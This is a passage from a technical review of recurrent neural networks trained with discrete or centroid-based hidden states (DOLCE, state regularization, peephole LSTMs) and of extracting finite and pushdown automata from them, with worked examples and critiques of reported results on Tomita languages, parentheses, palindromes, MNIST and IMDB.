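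This result is consistent with Zeng and colleagues' success with hard thresholds. Das and Mozer trained on fewer and shorter strings, so more wrong automata fit their data.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Das and Mozer replaced every run that did not reach zero error on the training set, for all five methods. The averages therefore describe how well a network generalizes once it has fitted the training data. This is a fair thing to measure, since a user can also see the training error and discard failed runs. But the averages don't show how many runs it takes to get a successful one. If one method succeeds nine times in ten and another once in ten, ten successes take about 11 runs with the first and about 100 with the second, and the bar charts would not show the difference. The 1993 paper doesn't give the number of failed runs for any method.

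They also chose the learning rate and λ separately for each language, by what they call quick experimentation. They aimed for convergence on the training set, so the test strings did not guide the choice. They also tuned the learning parameters of the other methods, but DOLCE had more to tune because the alternatives have no λ and no initial number of centres.

More seriously, the paper doesn't state the lengths of the test strings, even though drift shows up mainly on long ones. Language 1 contains exactly one string of each length. If its 1,500 positive test strings were all different, the longest had about 1,500 symbols, which would be an extremely demanding test. More likely, the set contained many repeats. The training set certainly did, because it had at least 25 positive examples of at most 10 symbols, and language 1 has only 11 such strings, counting the empty one. The test sets for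 languages 1 and 2 may each contain far fewer than 3,000 distinct strings.

Since each language had only one training set, the ten runs measure sensitivity to the initial weights but not to the choice of training strings. The paper reports the number of misclassified strings but doesn't show any extracted automaton, so it doesn't establish how often DOLCE found the minimal machine. The ordering of the methods is decent evidence that clustering during training helps on small, clean data sets, but the size of the advantage is much less certain.

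### Software-process data

Das and Mozer end with an early result on a harder problem, predicting the next operation in records of software development. They report predictions at least three times as accurate as those of an ordinary recurrent network, although they doubt that a small finite machine could describe such noisy data.

Cook and Wolf (1996), in *Discovering Models of Software Processes from Event-Based Data*, extended Das and Mozer's code to handle more than two symbols and tried it on the same kind of problem. One of their examples was a short stream of edits, reviews and check-ins that always followed one of two orders. The network produced a three-state machine that allowed both orders, but also allowed sequences that never occur in the stream, such as repeated check-ins. On a larger benchmark, the network took on the order of 1,000 seconds, while two methods without neural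 networks took about 10. Cook and Wolf rated its tolerance of noise as good, but found its many parameters hard to set and judged it too immature for practical use.

The two reports are compatible because Das and Mozer compared DOLCE only with another neural network. The annealing rule also suits this task poorly. Either a review or a check-in may follow an edit, and the past does not always determine which. Some prediction error is therefore unavoidable, so a spread proportional to that error never shrinks to zero. Cook and Wolf obtained their states by grouping similar hidden vectors after training, a step that discrete training is supposed to make unnecessary.

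### Denoising without a list of states

Twenty-five years later, Mozer, Kazakov and Lindsey (2018), in *State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks*, started from nearly the same premise, that inaccurate weights act like noise in the hidden state. Their network replaces the list of centres with an attractor network, a small recurrent network that takes in the hidden vector after each symbol and updates itself several times until it settles. They add Gaussian noise to hidden vectors from the current network and train the attractor network to recover the originals. The amount of noise stays fixed during training. With too little noise, the attractor network changes little, and with too much, different states collapse into one.

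They also ran the control missing from the 1993 comparison, a network with the same architecture but no denoising loss. One task was parity, deciding whether a string of ten bits contains an odd number of 1s. They trained on 256 strings, tested on the other 768 and repeated the experiment 100 times. The denoised network generalized better than both the ordinary network and the control. On the Reber grammar, a small finite-state language often used as a test, the denoised network again did best, but the control did worse than the ordinary network, so the extra components helped on that task only when combined with the denoising loss.

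Parity needs only two states, but the denoised network did not get close to two. When Mozer and colleagues divided each hidden unit's range into eight intervals, the entropy of the resulting patterns was 3.70 for the denoised network and 4.03 for the ordinary one. Even if these figures are in bits, 3.70 corresponds to about 13 equally common patterns. The denoising loss improved accuracy, but nobody could read a two-state automaton directly off the hidden states.

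## Learned centroids on regular languages

DOLCE needs a centre, a prior and a spread for every state, plus an entropy term and an annealing rule. In 2019, Wang and Niepert proposed a simpler module, state regularization, which keeps only the centres, called centroids, and a single temperature. They designed it to be added to gated networks such as GRUs and LSTMs. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (Wang, Lawrence and Niepert, 2022) added a second extraction rule and more ways to choose the next hidden state.

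### The cell in two parts

At each step, the network first runs an ordinary update, such as that of a GRU:

u = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

A plain GRU would pass u on as its hidden state. A state-regularized GRU instead compares u with k centroids, s₁ to sₖ, each with as many entries as the hidden state. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

αᵢ = exp(u · sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(u · sⱼ / τ)

Here u · sᵢ is the dot product of the two vectors, τ is the temperature, and αᵢ is the probability of moving to state i. The centroids start at random values between −0.5 and 0.5, and gradient descent trains them together with the other weights.

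An early version of the 2019 paper also allows a softmax over −|u − sᵢ|/τ, the negative distance from u to each centroid divided by the temperature. Wang and Niepert dropped this option from the published version. Unlike the dot product, it limits how strongly the softmax can favor one centroid over another. The distances from u to two centroids differ by at most the distance between those centroids, so the odds between them can't exceed exp(|sᵢ − sⱼ|/τ). With centroids at −1 and +1 and a temperature of 1, the closer one gets at most 88% of the weight, wherever u is.

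Each string begins with a start symbol and finishes with an end symbol. The start symbol takes the network from its initial vector to a centroid, which serves as a start state that doesn't have to be chosen in advance. The end symbol triggers one more ordinary update, whose result goes to the classifier without passing through the centroids.

### Ways to form the next hidden state

The most direct way to turn the probabilities α into a hidden state is to draw one centroid at random according to them. But a random draw isn't differentiable with respect to the weights, so ordinary backpropagation can't train through it. Wang and Niepert mention reinforcement learning as an alternative but describe it as often less stable and less efficient.

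They therefore used a mixture in their experiments:

hₜ = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ

Wang and colleagues (2022) add two methods that aim to stay closer to a discrete choice. One takes the centroid with the highest probability and relies on a softmax at very low temperature to provide the gradient. The other adds random noise to the scores before the softmax:

αᵢ = exp((u · sᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((u · sⱼ + gⱼ)/τ), with g = −ln(−ln v)

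where v is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 for each centroid. This is Gumbel noise. Its useful property is that the centroid with the highest noisy score is an exact random draw from the softmax of the original scores at temperature 1. The smooth formula approximates that draw and still has a gradient.

A single hidden unit with centroids at −1 and +1 shows how the methods differ. Suppose the ordinary update gives u = 0.9. The scores are −0.9 and 0.9, so the upper centroid gets a weight of 1/(1 + exp(−1.8/τ)). At a temperature of τ = 1, this weight is 0.858, and the mixture is 0.858 − 0.142 = 0.716. At τ = 0.1, the lower centroid's weight is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and the mixture is within 10⁻⁷ of 1.

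| Method | Next hidden state at τ = 1 | Next hidden state at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | +1 in 86% of draws, otherwise −1 | +1 almost always |
| Highest probability | +1 | +1 |
| Gumbel noise | random, above 0 in 86% of draws | random, usually close to +1 or −1, above 0 in 86% of draws |
| Mixture | 0.716 | 0.99999997 |

With Gumbel noise, a low temperature τ makes each choice discrete but no less random, because the noise is added before the division by τ. The network still goes to the lower centroid 14% of the time.

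The low-temperature softmax is differentiable, as Wang and colleagues (2022) point out, but its gradient is far too small to be useful except near a tie. For these two centroids the mixture is tanh(u/τ), whose slope at u = 0.9 is 0.49 at a temperature of 1 but less than a millionth at 0.1. Zeng and colleagues dealt with the same problem by substituting the sigmoid's slope, and Das and Mozer by keeping the spreads large until the error had fallen.

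### Sampling gives a probabilistic automaton

A probabilistic finite automaton is like a DFA except that each state-symbol pair has a fixed probability distribution over next states instead of a single next state. Wang and Niepert prove that a memory-less state-regularized network that samples its centroids has exactly the transition behavior of such an automaton.

The proof takes two different strings after which the network has drawn the same centroid, s_q. Both runs then read the same symbol a.

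1. The network is memory-less, so the update receives only s_q and the code for a. These are the same in both runs.
2. The weights are the same too, so both runs compute the same u.
3. The centroids don't change between runs, so both compute the same α.

The distribution over next states therefore depends only on q and a, which is all that the definition requires.

An LSTM fails at the first point because of its cell state. The published version replaces "memory-less" with "without ∞-memory" and explains the new term by noting that a GRU's hidden state stays between −1 and 1, while a cell state can grow without limit. But the proof doesn't use that range. An LSTM with its cell state clipped to the same interval would still pass that state on along with the centroid, so the proof would still fail.

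The result extends to several layers if each layer has its own centroids. The state then consists of each layer's current centroid, so two layers with 50 centroids each allow up to 2,500 states.

### A temperature near zero gives a DFA

The second theorem covers both sampling and mixtures. As τ approaches zero, a memory-less state-regularized network makes the same transitions as a deterministic finite automaton.

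Let bᵢ be the score of centroid i, and let M be the centroid with the highest score. Write εᵢ for the gap b_M − bᵢ. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(b_M/τ) gives

α_M = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−εᵢ/τ)), with the sum over all i except M

Every gap is positive, so as τ goes to 0, every term in the sum goes to 0 and the probability α_M goes to 1. A random draw then almost certainly picks s_M, and the mixture approaches s_M. By the argument of the first theorem, M depends only on the previous centroid and the symbol, so the transitions form a DFA.

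Wang and Niepert assume "without loss of generality" that one centroid has the unique highest score, but this excludes ties. If two centroids tie for the highest score, they split the weight equally at every temperature, so sampling still chooses between them with equal probability and the mixture stays halfway between them. Exact ties are very unlikely with trained real-valued weights, so this hardly matters in practice.

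Near-ties matter more, because they determine how low the temperature has to be. With k centroids and a smallest gap of ε, the other centroids together get less than δ of the weight if

τ ≤ ε / ln((k − 1)/δ)

For 50 centroids, a gap of 1 and δ = 0.01, the temperature has to be about 0.12 or lower.

If no pair of a centroid and a symbol produces a tie for the highest score, the network follows the DFA on strings of every length at some positive temperature, not only in the limit of zero temperature. There are finitely many such pairs, so the smallest gap between the highest score and the next highest is positive. A hidden state that starts close enough to a centroid therefore still has the right highest score after the next symbol. At a low enough temperature, the new mixture is then at least as close to its own centroid as the old one was, so small errors don't add up over a long string.

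### Mixtures at temperature 1

The experiments on regular languages used mixtures at temperature τ = 1. The theorems don't apply there, since the first requires sampling and the second requires a temperature near zero.

Suppose the centroids are again at −1 and +1, and the next update on some symbol is u = h − 0.6. The network visits the upper centroid twice, first with u = 0.9 and later with u = 0.5. Both visits count as the same discrete state because the upper centroid has the higher probability each time, but the hidden states are 0.716 and 0.462. After the next symbol, u is 0.116 in the first case and −0.138 in the second, so the network stays at the upper centroid the first time and moves to the lower one the second time. The same discrete state and symbol therefore lead to different next states, which violates the condition for exact extraction.

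Hardening this network gives yet another result. If the hidden state is exactly 1 on both visits, u is 0.4 after the next symbol, and the network always stays at the upper centroid.

A mixture of centroids also does not necessarily prevent drift, although Wang and Niepert argue that state regularization stabilizes hidden states on long strings. They describe drift as growth in the hidden values, whereas the clusters of Zeng and colleagues moved towards the middle and mixed. In the small example, if each update only copies h into u, the value falls from 0.716 to 0.61 to 0.55 and continues towards zero. At a temperature of 0.5, it would settle near 0.96.

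A temperature of 1 is less of a problem than it looks with one hidden unit, because Wang and Niepert used 100 units and dot products grow with the number of units. Two centroids with 100 random entries between −0.5 and 0.5 have a dot product near zero, give or take about 0.8, while the dot product of a centroid with itself is about 8.3. If u equals one of 50 such centroids, the softmax gives that centroid about 98% of the weight before any training.

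Training can also sharpen the choice without changing τ, by moving the centroids farther from zero. With centroids at −3 and +3, u = 0.9 puts the hidden state at 99% of the distance from zero to the upper centroid, compared with 72% for centroids at −1 and +1. Setting τ to 1 therefore doesn't determine how sharp the choice is. Unlike DOLCE, state regularization has no rule that forces the choice to harden as the error falls, so training hardens it only if that reduces the error.

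Wang and Niepert give some direct evidence for hardening. They plot the transition probabilities of GRUs with ten centroids on Tomita language 1, at six temperatures from 0.1 to 50, as the networks read the start symbol, a 1 and a 0. Up to τ = 1, nearly all the probability goes to one centroid at each step, and the networks use only as many centroids as the language needs. Wang and Niepert describe this behaviour as "almost identical" to that of a DFA in the caption, but drop the "almost" in the main text. The word matters for exact extraction, and a two-symbol string on the simplest language is weak evidence for dropping it. In an LSTM version trained on balanced parentheses, the top probability averaged only 0.83.

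### Extraction by counting transitions

Because mixtures can lead from the same top centroid to different successors, the extraction algorithm works from counts:

1. Feed in the start symbol. The centroid with the highest probability becomes the start state.
2. Run the network on every string in a data set. After each symbol, note which centroid has the highest probability, and add 1 to the count for that combination of previous centroid, symbol and new centroid.
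3. For each centroid and symbol, keep the most frequent successor and discard the others.

Suppose a network has learned "no 000" and uses centroids 7, 12, 31 and 44 for states A, B, C and D. The start symbol leads to centroid 7. On 10010, the network goes to 7, 12, 31, 7 and 12. On 100010, it goes to 7, 12, 31, 44, 44 and 44. A third string, 01, takes it to 12 and back to 7. The counts are:

| Previous centroid | On 0 | On 1 |
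|---|---|---|
| 7 (A) | to 12, four times | to 7, twice |
| 12 (B) | to 31, twice | to 7, once |
| 31 (C) | to 44, once | to 7, once |
| 44 (D) | to 44, once | to 44, once |

Three strings fill in all eight entries. Without the third, the entry for B on 1 would be empty, and the algorithm would have to choose among successors that all have a count of zero. The entries for the 46 centroids that this network never visits are also empty, but no path from the start state reaches those centroids, so one can delete them.

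The algorithm returns only the transitions. To find the accepting states, one can feed in the end symbol from each centroid and check the classifier's output.

So far, every entry has a single successor. In a larger data set, C on 0 might lead to centroid 44 in 950 cases and to centroid 31 in 12. The algorithm keeps 44, which is right for the language. But in those 12 cases the network failed to register the third 0, and it may well have accepted strings that contain 000. The extracted DFA leaves out these errors. Extraction after training uses the same kind of majority vote, but here the network supplies the clusters itself and training has taken them into account.

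A majority vote can produce an automaton that matches neither the trained network nor its hardened version. In the example with u = h − 0.6, the hardened network always stays at the upper centroid. If most visits have u = 0.5, the vote records a move to the lower centroid, but the trained network doesn't always make that move.

An exact alternative is to switch the network to hard choices and compute each transition with a single step from the centroid itself, as in the general method for discrete networks. The resulting automaton describes the hardened network perfectly, and comparing the outputs of the original and hardened networks on test strings would show how much the hardening changed. If every entry in the table has only one successor, so that nothing is discarded, the condition for exact extraction held on all the strings in the data set. The papers don't report how many transitions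 were discarded.

Wang and Niepert state that the extracted transitions are identical to those of the learned DFA as τ approaches zero. The 2022 paper describes them as becoming "increasingly identical", which is more accurate when the temperature τ is positive.

Wang and colleagues (2022) also describe a rule that records the top probability for each observed transition and keeps the successor with the highest average. This rule ignores how often a transition occurs. Suppose that on a 0, C goes to centroid 44 in 950 cases, with an average probability of 0.97, and to centroid 31 once, with a probability of 0.99. The rule keeps the transition to centroid 31, so state D becomes unreachable and the automaton accepts every string. Counting transitions seems safer, at least for regular languages.

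### Results on the Tomita languages

Wang and Niepert trained single-layer GRUs with 100 units on data from Weiss and colleagues' code. The training strings had up to 22 symbols and the validation strings up to 28. For each language, they first trained a plain GRU. If it reached 100% training accuracy within an hour, they also trained a state-regularized GRU with 50 centroids and a temperature of 1.

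| Language | Training strings | Of these, in the language | Correct minimal DFA extracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 265 | 12 | yes |
| 2 | 257 | 6 | yes |
| 3 | 2,141 | 1,028 | yes |
| 4 | 2,571 | 1,335 | yes |
| 5 | 1,651 | 771 | no |
| 6 | 2,523 | 1,221 | no |
| 7 | 1,561 | 745 | yes |

The algorithm returned the correct minimal DFA for languages 1 to 4 and 7. Plain and regularized GRUs took almost the same time to train. The extracted DFAs are much stronger evidence than accuracy that training found the rule, especially for languages 1 and 2, where a network that rejects every string gets 95.5% and 97.7% of the training strings right, respectively.

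The networks had 50 centroids available but apparently used no more than the number of states in the minimal DFA. This is surprising because state regularization has no counterpart to DOLCE's entropy term, which removed spare states.

The gradient offers a partial explanation. For a single hidden unit and a given u,

∂h/∂sᵢ = αᵢ · (1 + (sᵢ − h)·u/τ)

A centroid with a tiny probability therefore gets a tiny gradient and hardly moves, so centroids that are unused early in training tend to stay unused. This doesn't explain why two centroids never came to represent the same state. The extraction algorithm may hide some of these duplicates, because it discards minority transitions, and a centroid reached only through them disappears from the DFA. A minimal extracted automaton is good evidence that the network uses few centroids, but a count of all the visited centroids would have been more direct.

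On languages 5 and 6, neither the plain nor the regularized GRU reached 100% accuracy, and the extraction did not return the correct DFA. The main text of the 2019 paper mentions only the five successes, and the failures appear in an appendix. Wang and Niepert report that the regularized GRU reached 97.2% on training strings and 96.8% on validation strings, but they don't say for which of the two languages. The training figure means about 46 mistakes if it is for language 5, or about 71 if it is for language 6. Giving the same answer for every string would get only slightly more than half of either set right, so the networks had learned a good deal. Both languages require a network to count in cycles. The plain GRU also had difficulty with them, which suggests that the centroids were not the main obstacle.

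An exact extraction from a network that makes dozens of mistakes should return a wrong DFA, so it is a little unfair to call this result an extraction failure. Wang and Niepert don't report whether the DFA made the same mistakes as the network, though these two imperfect networks would have been the best test of their claim to extract the true underlying automaton. They suggest two-layer GRUs, which Weiss and colleagues used, as a next step.

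Even for the successful languages, only the extracted DFA is guaranteed to answer correctly on strings of every length. The trained network has no such guarantee, because it passes mixtures of centroids from step to step and was validated only on strings of at most 28 symbols. Making the network choose one centroid at each step, and checking every single-step transition against the DFA, would have extended the guarantee to this hardened version of the network.

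The 2022 paper presents the same Tomita results in almost the same words and with the same settings, so it probably doesn't report a second experiment. Neither paper reports how often training succeeds across runs with different initial weights. The published 2019 paper links to code. The early version lists RMSProp as the training algorithm for all tasks, while the published version lists ADADELTA for regular languages.

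### When the mixture equals DOLCE's estimate

Wang and Niepert name the thresholded networks of Zeng and colleagues as the most similar earlier work, and contrast them with their own fully differentiable cell. DOLCE is closer still, because it also learned an explicit set of states with a differentiable module, 26 years earlier. Neither the 2019 nor the 2022 paper cites it.

In the notation of state regularization, with u for the noisy vector, s for the centres and one spread σ for all of them, the weights in DOLCE's average are

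P(i | u) ∝ qᵢ · exp(−|u − sᵢ|² / 2σ²)

where qᵢ is the prior of centre i. The squared distance expands to

|u − sᵢ|² = |u|² − 2 u · sᵢ + |sᵢ|²

The term |u|² is the same for every centre, so it cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to 1. What remains is

P(i | u) ∝ qᵢ · exp(−|sᵢ|² / 2σ²) · exp(u · sᵢ / σ²)

If all the priors are equal and all the centres have the same length, the first two factors also cancel, and the last factor gives exactly the softmax of state regularization, with τ = σ². The mixture of centroids then equals Das and Mozer's soft estimate. The centroids at −1 and +1 satisfy these conditions, so a DOLCE module with σ = 1 would also turn 0.9 into 0.716.

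When the centroids differ in length, state regularization acts like DOLCE with priors proportional to exp(|sᵢ|²/2τ), so a longer centroid has an advantage before the network receives any input. The effect can be severe. With centroids at 0.2 and 0.8 and equal priors, DOLCE assigns a value of 0.2 to the lower centroid, but the dot product gives 0.8 the higher score for every positive u, including 0.2 itself. In 100 dimensions, random centroids have similar lengths, so the two methods start out similar. A centroid whose squared length is one standard deviation above average starts with an implied prior only about 1.5 times the average one.

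The methods differ more in how they train. State regularization keeps τ at 1 with no annealing rule, so it is easier to set up, but it lacks DOLCE's guarantee that the state is discrete when the error is zero.

### Learned temperatures and later extraction methods

A learned temperature is a compromise between the two approaches. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration with Finite-State Probabilistic RNNs*, combined state regularization with Gumbel noise and trained the temperature τ along with the weights. They wanted to measure a network's uncertainty by running it several times on the same input and comparing the results. They report that the network can learn both deterministic and probabilistic automata. The temperature often fell during training, though no rule forced it to.

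Passing on the soft average of the centroids worked better than passing on a single centroid with a straight-through estimator for the gradient. Mixtures were easier to train, even though the model was built around random transitions between states.

Wang and colleagues (2020) also associate a small temperature τ with more deterministic behaviour. Under their formula, this holds only if the underlying probabilities also concentrate on one centroid. If the probabilities are 0.86 and 0.14, the network still moves to the less likely centroid in 14% of runs when τ is very small. A very large τ weights all centroids nearly equally, so the hidden state is almost the same in every run. A falling τ alone therefore doesn't show that a network has become a DFA.

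Researchers have also continued to work on extracting automata after training. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) infers automata from recorded runs of networks trained on the Tomita languages and on a new variant with decimal numbers as input symbols. Each automaton takes a few seconds to infer, and the results are on a par with those of earlier methods. Since extraction is already fast on languages this small, the reason to change the training is to guarantee that the automaton matches the network, which mixtures at temperature 1 don't quite do.

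Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) get a guarantee differently in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They study planning problems in which an agent sees only part of its situation and needs memory to act well. They train a recurrent network by reinforcement learning, then build a finite-state controller that imitates it. One of their two methods for building the controller trains a second, interpretable network to stand in for the first and lets the user control the number of memory states.

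The controller only approximates the original network, but Hudák and colleagues can calculate its expected reward exactly by combining it with their complete model of the planning problem. They could only estimate the recurrent network's reward by simulation. Because they then use the controller in place of the network, any mismatch between the two may lower the reward but can't invalidate the calculation. On problems with large state spaces, their method outperformed the best existing solvers. The same approach would work for a state-regularized GRU, by extracting the DFA, checking it against a specification, and deploying it instead of the GRU.

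## Learned centroids with extra memory and on real data

State regularization yields an exact automaton only when the network has no memory beyond its hidden state. Wang and Niepert also applied it to LSTMs, where the centroids restrict the hidden state but not the cell state. They wanted the hidden state to act as a small control unit and the cell state to store the rest, because some languages need more memory than any finite set of centroids can hold.

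### What the centroids leave out

Their main test language was balanced parentheses, over an alphabet of two brackets and 26 letters. A string belongs to the language if every bracket has a partner, as in (a(b)); the letters don't matter. The depth of a string is the largest number of brackets open at once. Up to a fixed depth D, the language is regular and its minimal DFA has D + 2 states, one for each number of open brackets from 0 to D, plus a dead state. Without a limit on depth, no finite automaton recognizes the language.

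A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack, a store in which it can read and replace only the top symbol. Its next move depends on its state, the input symbol and the top of the stack. If the input has only one kind of bracket, the stack only counts the open ones.

Suppose a regularized LSTM keeps this count in its cell state and has two centroids, "accept" when no bracket is open and "reject" otherwise. It is at the reject centroid after reading either `(` or `((`. A closing bracket then moves it to the accept centroid in the first case but leaves it at the reject centroid in the second. The same centroid and symbol lead to different next centroids, so the condition for exact extraction fails at any temperature.

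Counting transitions and keeping the most frequent one doesn't help. If the most frequent transition on a closing bracket leads from "reject" back to "reject", the extracted DFA accepts only strings without brackets. If it leads from "reject" to "accept", the DFA accepts `(()`. A complete description of this network has to include the cell state.

### Peephole connections

An LSTM updates its cell state c and then computes its output u from it:

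cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ ĉₜ

uₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and ĉ is the proposed new content, with entries between −1 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell state to keep, the input gate i sets how much of the new content to add, and the output gate o sets how much of the result to pass on. State regularization then replaces u with a mixture of centroids.

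In a standard LSTM, the gates depend on the current symbol and the previous hidden state. Once the hidden state is close to one of a few centroids, the gates have only coarse information about the memory they control. Peephole connections, which Gers and Schmidhuber introduced in 2000, give each gate direct access to its own entry of the cell state:

fₜ = σ(W xₜ + R hₜ₋₁ + p ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + b)

where p is a vector of trained weights. The input gate has the same form, and the output gate uses cₜ instead of cₜ₋₁. Wang and Niepert added peepholes so that the gates would depend on the same three things as a pushdown automaton's next move: the state, the input and the memory.

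For example, suppose one cell entry starts at 0, keeps its old value in full, and has a candidate update of +1 for an opening bracket, −1 for a closing bracket and 0 for a letter. If the input gate is always open, the string "())(" takes the count through 1, 0 and −1 and back to 0, the same final count as a balanced string. Now suppose the input gate equals σ(20c + 10), where c is the current count. The gate is almost fully open (0.99995) at a count of 0 and even more open above that, but almost shut (0.00005) at −1. After the unmatched closing bracket, the count therefore stays very close to −1, and the network can reject the string at the end.

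The network could do this without peepholes. It computes u from the cell state, so an unmatched bracket could send the network to a special centroid, which the gates would receive at the next step. But this is less direct, and training would have to reserve a centroid for it.

### Balanced parentheses

Wang and Niepert trained LSTMs with 100 units on strings with depths from 1 to 5. The models that used centroids had five. There was a large training set of 22,286 strings and a small one of 1,008. Wang and Niepert used the error on strings with depths from 6 to 10 to decide when to stop training, so only depths above 10 were completely unseen. Each figure below is the percentage of errors on 1,000 test strings.

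| Training set | Depth | Maximum length | Plain LSTM | Peepholes only | Centroids only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1–10 | 100 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Large | 10–20 | 100 | 33.4 | 30.8 | 25.5 | 0.1 |
| Large | 10–20 | 200 | 34.1 | 31.3 | 35.1 | 0.3 |
| Large | 5 | 200 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Large | 10 | 200 | 20.7 | 22.7 | 25.4 | 0.4 |
| Large | 20 | 1,000 | 54.3 | 54.0 | 49.6 | 2.0 |
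| Small | 1–10 | 100 | 6.8 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Small | 10–20 | 100 | 47.2 | 40.7 | 34.7 | 18.9 |
| Small | 10–20 | 200 | 47.9 | 44.0 | 35.2 | 19.6 |
| Small | 5 | 200 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Small | 10 | 200 | 40.9 | 36.2 | 27.9 | 13.8 |
| Small | 20 | 1,000 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 50.8 | 38.0 |

With the large training set, the network with both peepholes and centroids made 20 mistakes on the 1,000 strings of depth 20. The three networks with only one of these additions or neither got about half the strings wrong, so the improvement at this depth comes from the combination.

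Wang and Niepert say in their abstract that state regularization forces recurrent networks to work more like automata with external memory. The results on the large set hardly support this for centroids alone. The network with only centroids did worse than the plain LSTM in four of the six tests, including the one with the shallowest range of depths (3.8% against 0.5%). On the small set it did better in all six, though the difference at depth 20 was only about one percentage point.

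The published versions of this table disagree. An early version of Wang and Niepert's paper and the 2022 journal article by Wang and colleagues both leave out the network with only peepholes. For the large set, four of their six figures for "centroids only" are identical to the 2019 conference paper's figures for "peepholes only". At depth 20, for example, they give 54.0% for centroids alone, where the conference paper gives 49.6%. Most likely somebody copied the wrong column into the early version, and the mistake was carried over into the journal article. The discrepancy doesn't change the main result, since neither addition works on its own at depth 20 in either version.

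With the small training set, the combined network's error at depth 20 rose from 2.0% to 38.0%. So the design makes a counter easier to learn, but a thousand shallow examples weren't enough for the network to learn one.

The number of centroids also had some effect. On the small set, for depths 10 to 20 and lengths up to 100, the combined network had an error of 9.6% with two centroids, 18.9% with five and 19.2% with 50. The early version and the journal article describe the network as robust to this choice, which seems overstated, since the error nearly doubled between two centroids and five. At depth 20, however, two centroids (39.9%) were no better than five. The network mostly used two centroids, one for acceptance and one for rejection, however many were available.

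### Where the network stores the count

Wang and Niepert also trained networks with ten units and plotted their hidden and cell states on a string of depth 3. In the plain LSTM, the hidden state follows the number of open brackets, and the cell state follows it less closely. Both vectors drift as the string goes on.

In the network with centroids and peepholes, the hidden state switches between two vectors, one for accept and one for reject. A single entry of the cell state rises by 1 at each opening bracket and falls by 1 at each closing bracket. The gates are almost fully open or shut, and the plot shows no drift.

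A count extends to new depths more easily in the unbounded cell state than in the bounded hidden state, because training on depths up to 5 does not train the network to leave room for 15 more levels. Keeping the count also depends on nearly saturated gates. With a forget gate of 0.99, a count of 1 falls to 0.37 after 100 symbols and almost to 0 after 1,000.

The plots are good evidence of how one small network works, but they cover only one short string. The hidden state could also carry more than one bit, because these networks pass on mixtures of centroids. In the 100-unit version, the largest weight averaged 0.83, and nearly all the rest went to one other centroid. The hidden state often lay between the two, and its exact position could hold part of the count. Forcing the network to choose a single centroid at each step and measuring the error at depth 20 again would test this, but none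 of the papers reports doing so.

### Palindromes and copying

A counter is not enough for palindromes, strings that consist of a word followed by its reverse. The network has to remember the letters themselves and their order, which a pushdown automaton does by putting them on its stack. Wang and Niepert trained on about 230,000 strings of at most 25 letters, roughly half of them palindromes, and tested on longer ones:

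| Maximum test length | Plain LSTM | Peepholes only | Centroids only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31.2% | 28.4% | 28.0% | 10.5% |
| 200 | 42.0% | 36.2% | 36.0% | 16.7% |
| 500 | 47.7% | 41.5% | 44.6% | 29.8% |

The combination again did much better than either addition alone. But the network's error nearly triples between 100 and 500 letters, while a machine with a working stack would make no mistakes at any length. Wang and Niepert's comparison with a pushdown automaton therefore fits the bracket counter much better than it fits the palindrome network.

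Another experiment used a copying task, in which the network reads ten symbols, then a long run of blanks, and then must reproduce the ten symbols. With 100 blanks, the plain LSTM and the LSTM with centroids and peepholes both beat a strategy that remembers nothing, and the one with centroids and peepholes learned faster. With 500 blanks, the plain LSTM barely beat that strategy, and the LSTM with centroids and peepholes did somewhat better. The plots don't include an LSTM with peepholes but no centroids, so it is unclear how much the centroids contributed here.

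### A discrete stack

Zeng and colleagues had combined discrete states with extra memory in 1994. They attached an external stack of discrete symbols to their thresholded network to learn deterministic pushdown automata. They extended the pseudo-gradient to minimize a composite error function that covers the different situations that come up in learning.

If each move in this design depends only on the pattern of thresholded units, the input symbol and the top of the stack, then a finite table can list every possible move. Running the network for one step from each combination fills in the table, as for an ordinary thresholded network, and gives an exact pushdown automaton. With an LSTM, whose cell state is unconstrained, one would first have to show that a real-valued cell entry behaves like a whole number on every input.

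Zeng and colleagues report success on some simple pushdown automata, but also say that training can overfit or fail to converge. A wrong discrete action on the stack changes its contents for every later step, so a rough substitute for the gradient plausibly works less well here than for finite automata. The LSTM's cell state changes smoothly and is much easier to train, but it does not give an exact description.

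### Mixtures and near-discrete choices on real data

Wang and Niepert tested the mixture of centroids, at a temperature of 1, on two standard classification tasks with real data. In sequential MNIST, the network reads an image of a handwritten digit one pixel at a time, over 784 steps, and then identifies the digit. In the IMDB task, it classifies a film review as positive or negative. Wang and colleagues (2022) added results for their two near-discrete methods, the most probable centroid and Gumbel noise.

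| Network | MNIST error | IMDB error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 2.3% | 10.1% |
| Peepholes only | 1.5% | 10.3% |
| Centroids only, mixture | 1.4% | 9.4% |
| Both, mixture | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| Both, most probable centroid | 4.1% | 11.1% |
| Both, Gumbel noise | 6.7% | 11.0% |

The regularized networks had 100 centroids for MNIST and ten for IMDB. Mixtures lowered the error on both tasks, while the two near-discrete methods had higher error than the plain LSTM. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, the network with peepholes alone made about 150 mistakes, compared with 80 for the network using the mixture, 410 for the one using the most probable centroid, and 670 for the one using Gumbel noise.

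Difficulty in training is a more likely cause of the loss than lack of storage, because a low-temperature softmax provides little gradient. The near-discrete networks still had a free cell state with 256 entries, so lack of storage probably doesn't explain the whole loss.

Gumbel noise adds a different problem, since the choices stay random at any temperature. If each step had a 0.1% chance of going to the wrong centroid, only 46% of runs over 784 pixels would be free of errors, compared with 76% over a review of average length (278 words). That would fit the much larger loss on MNIST. But the journal article gives no temperature for either near-discrete method, so it is hard to say whether better settings would have closed the gap.

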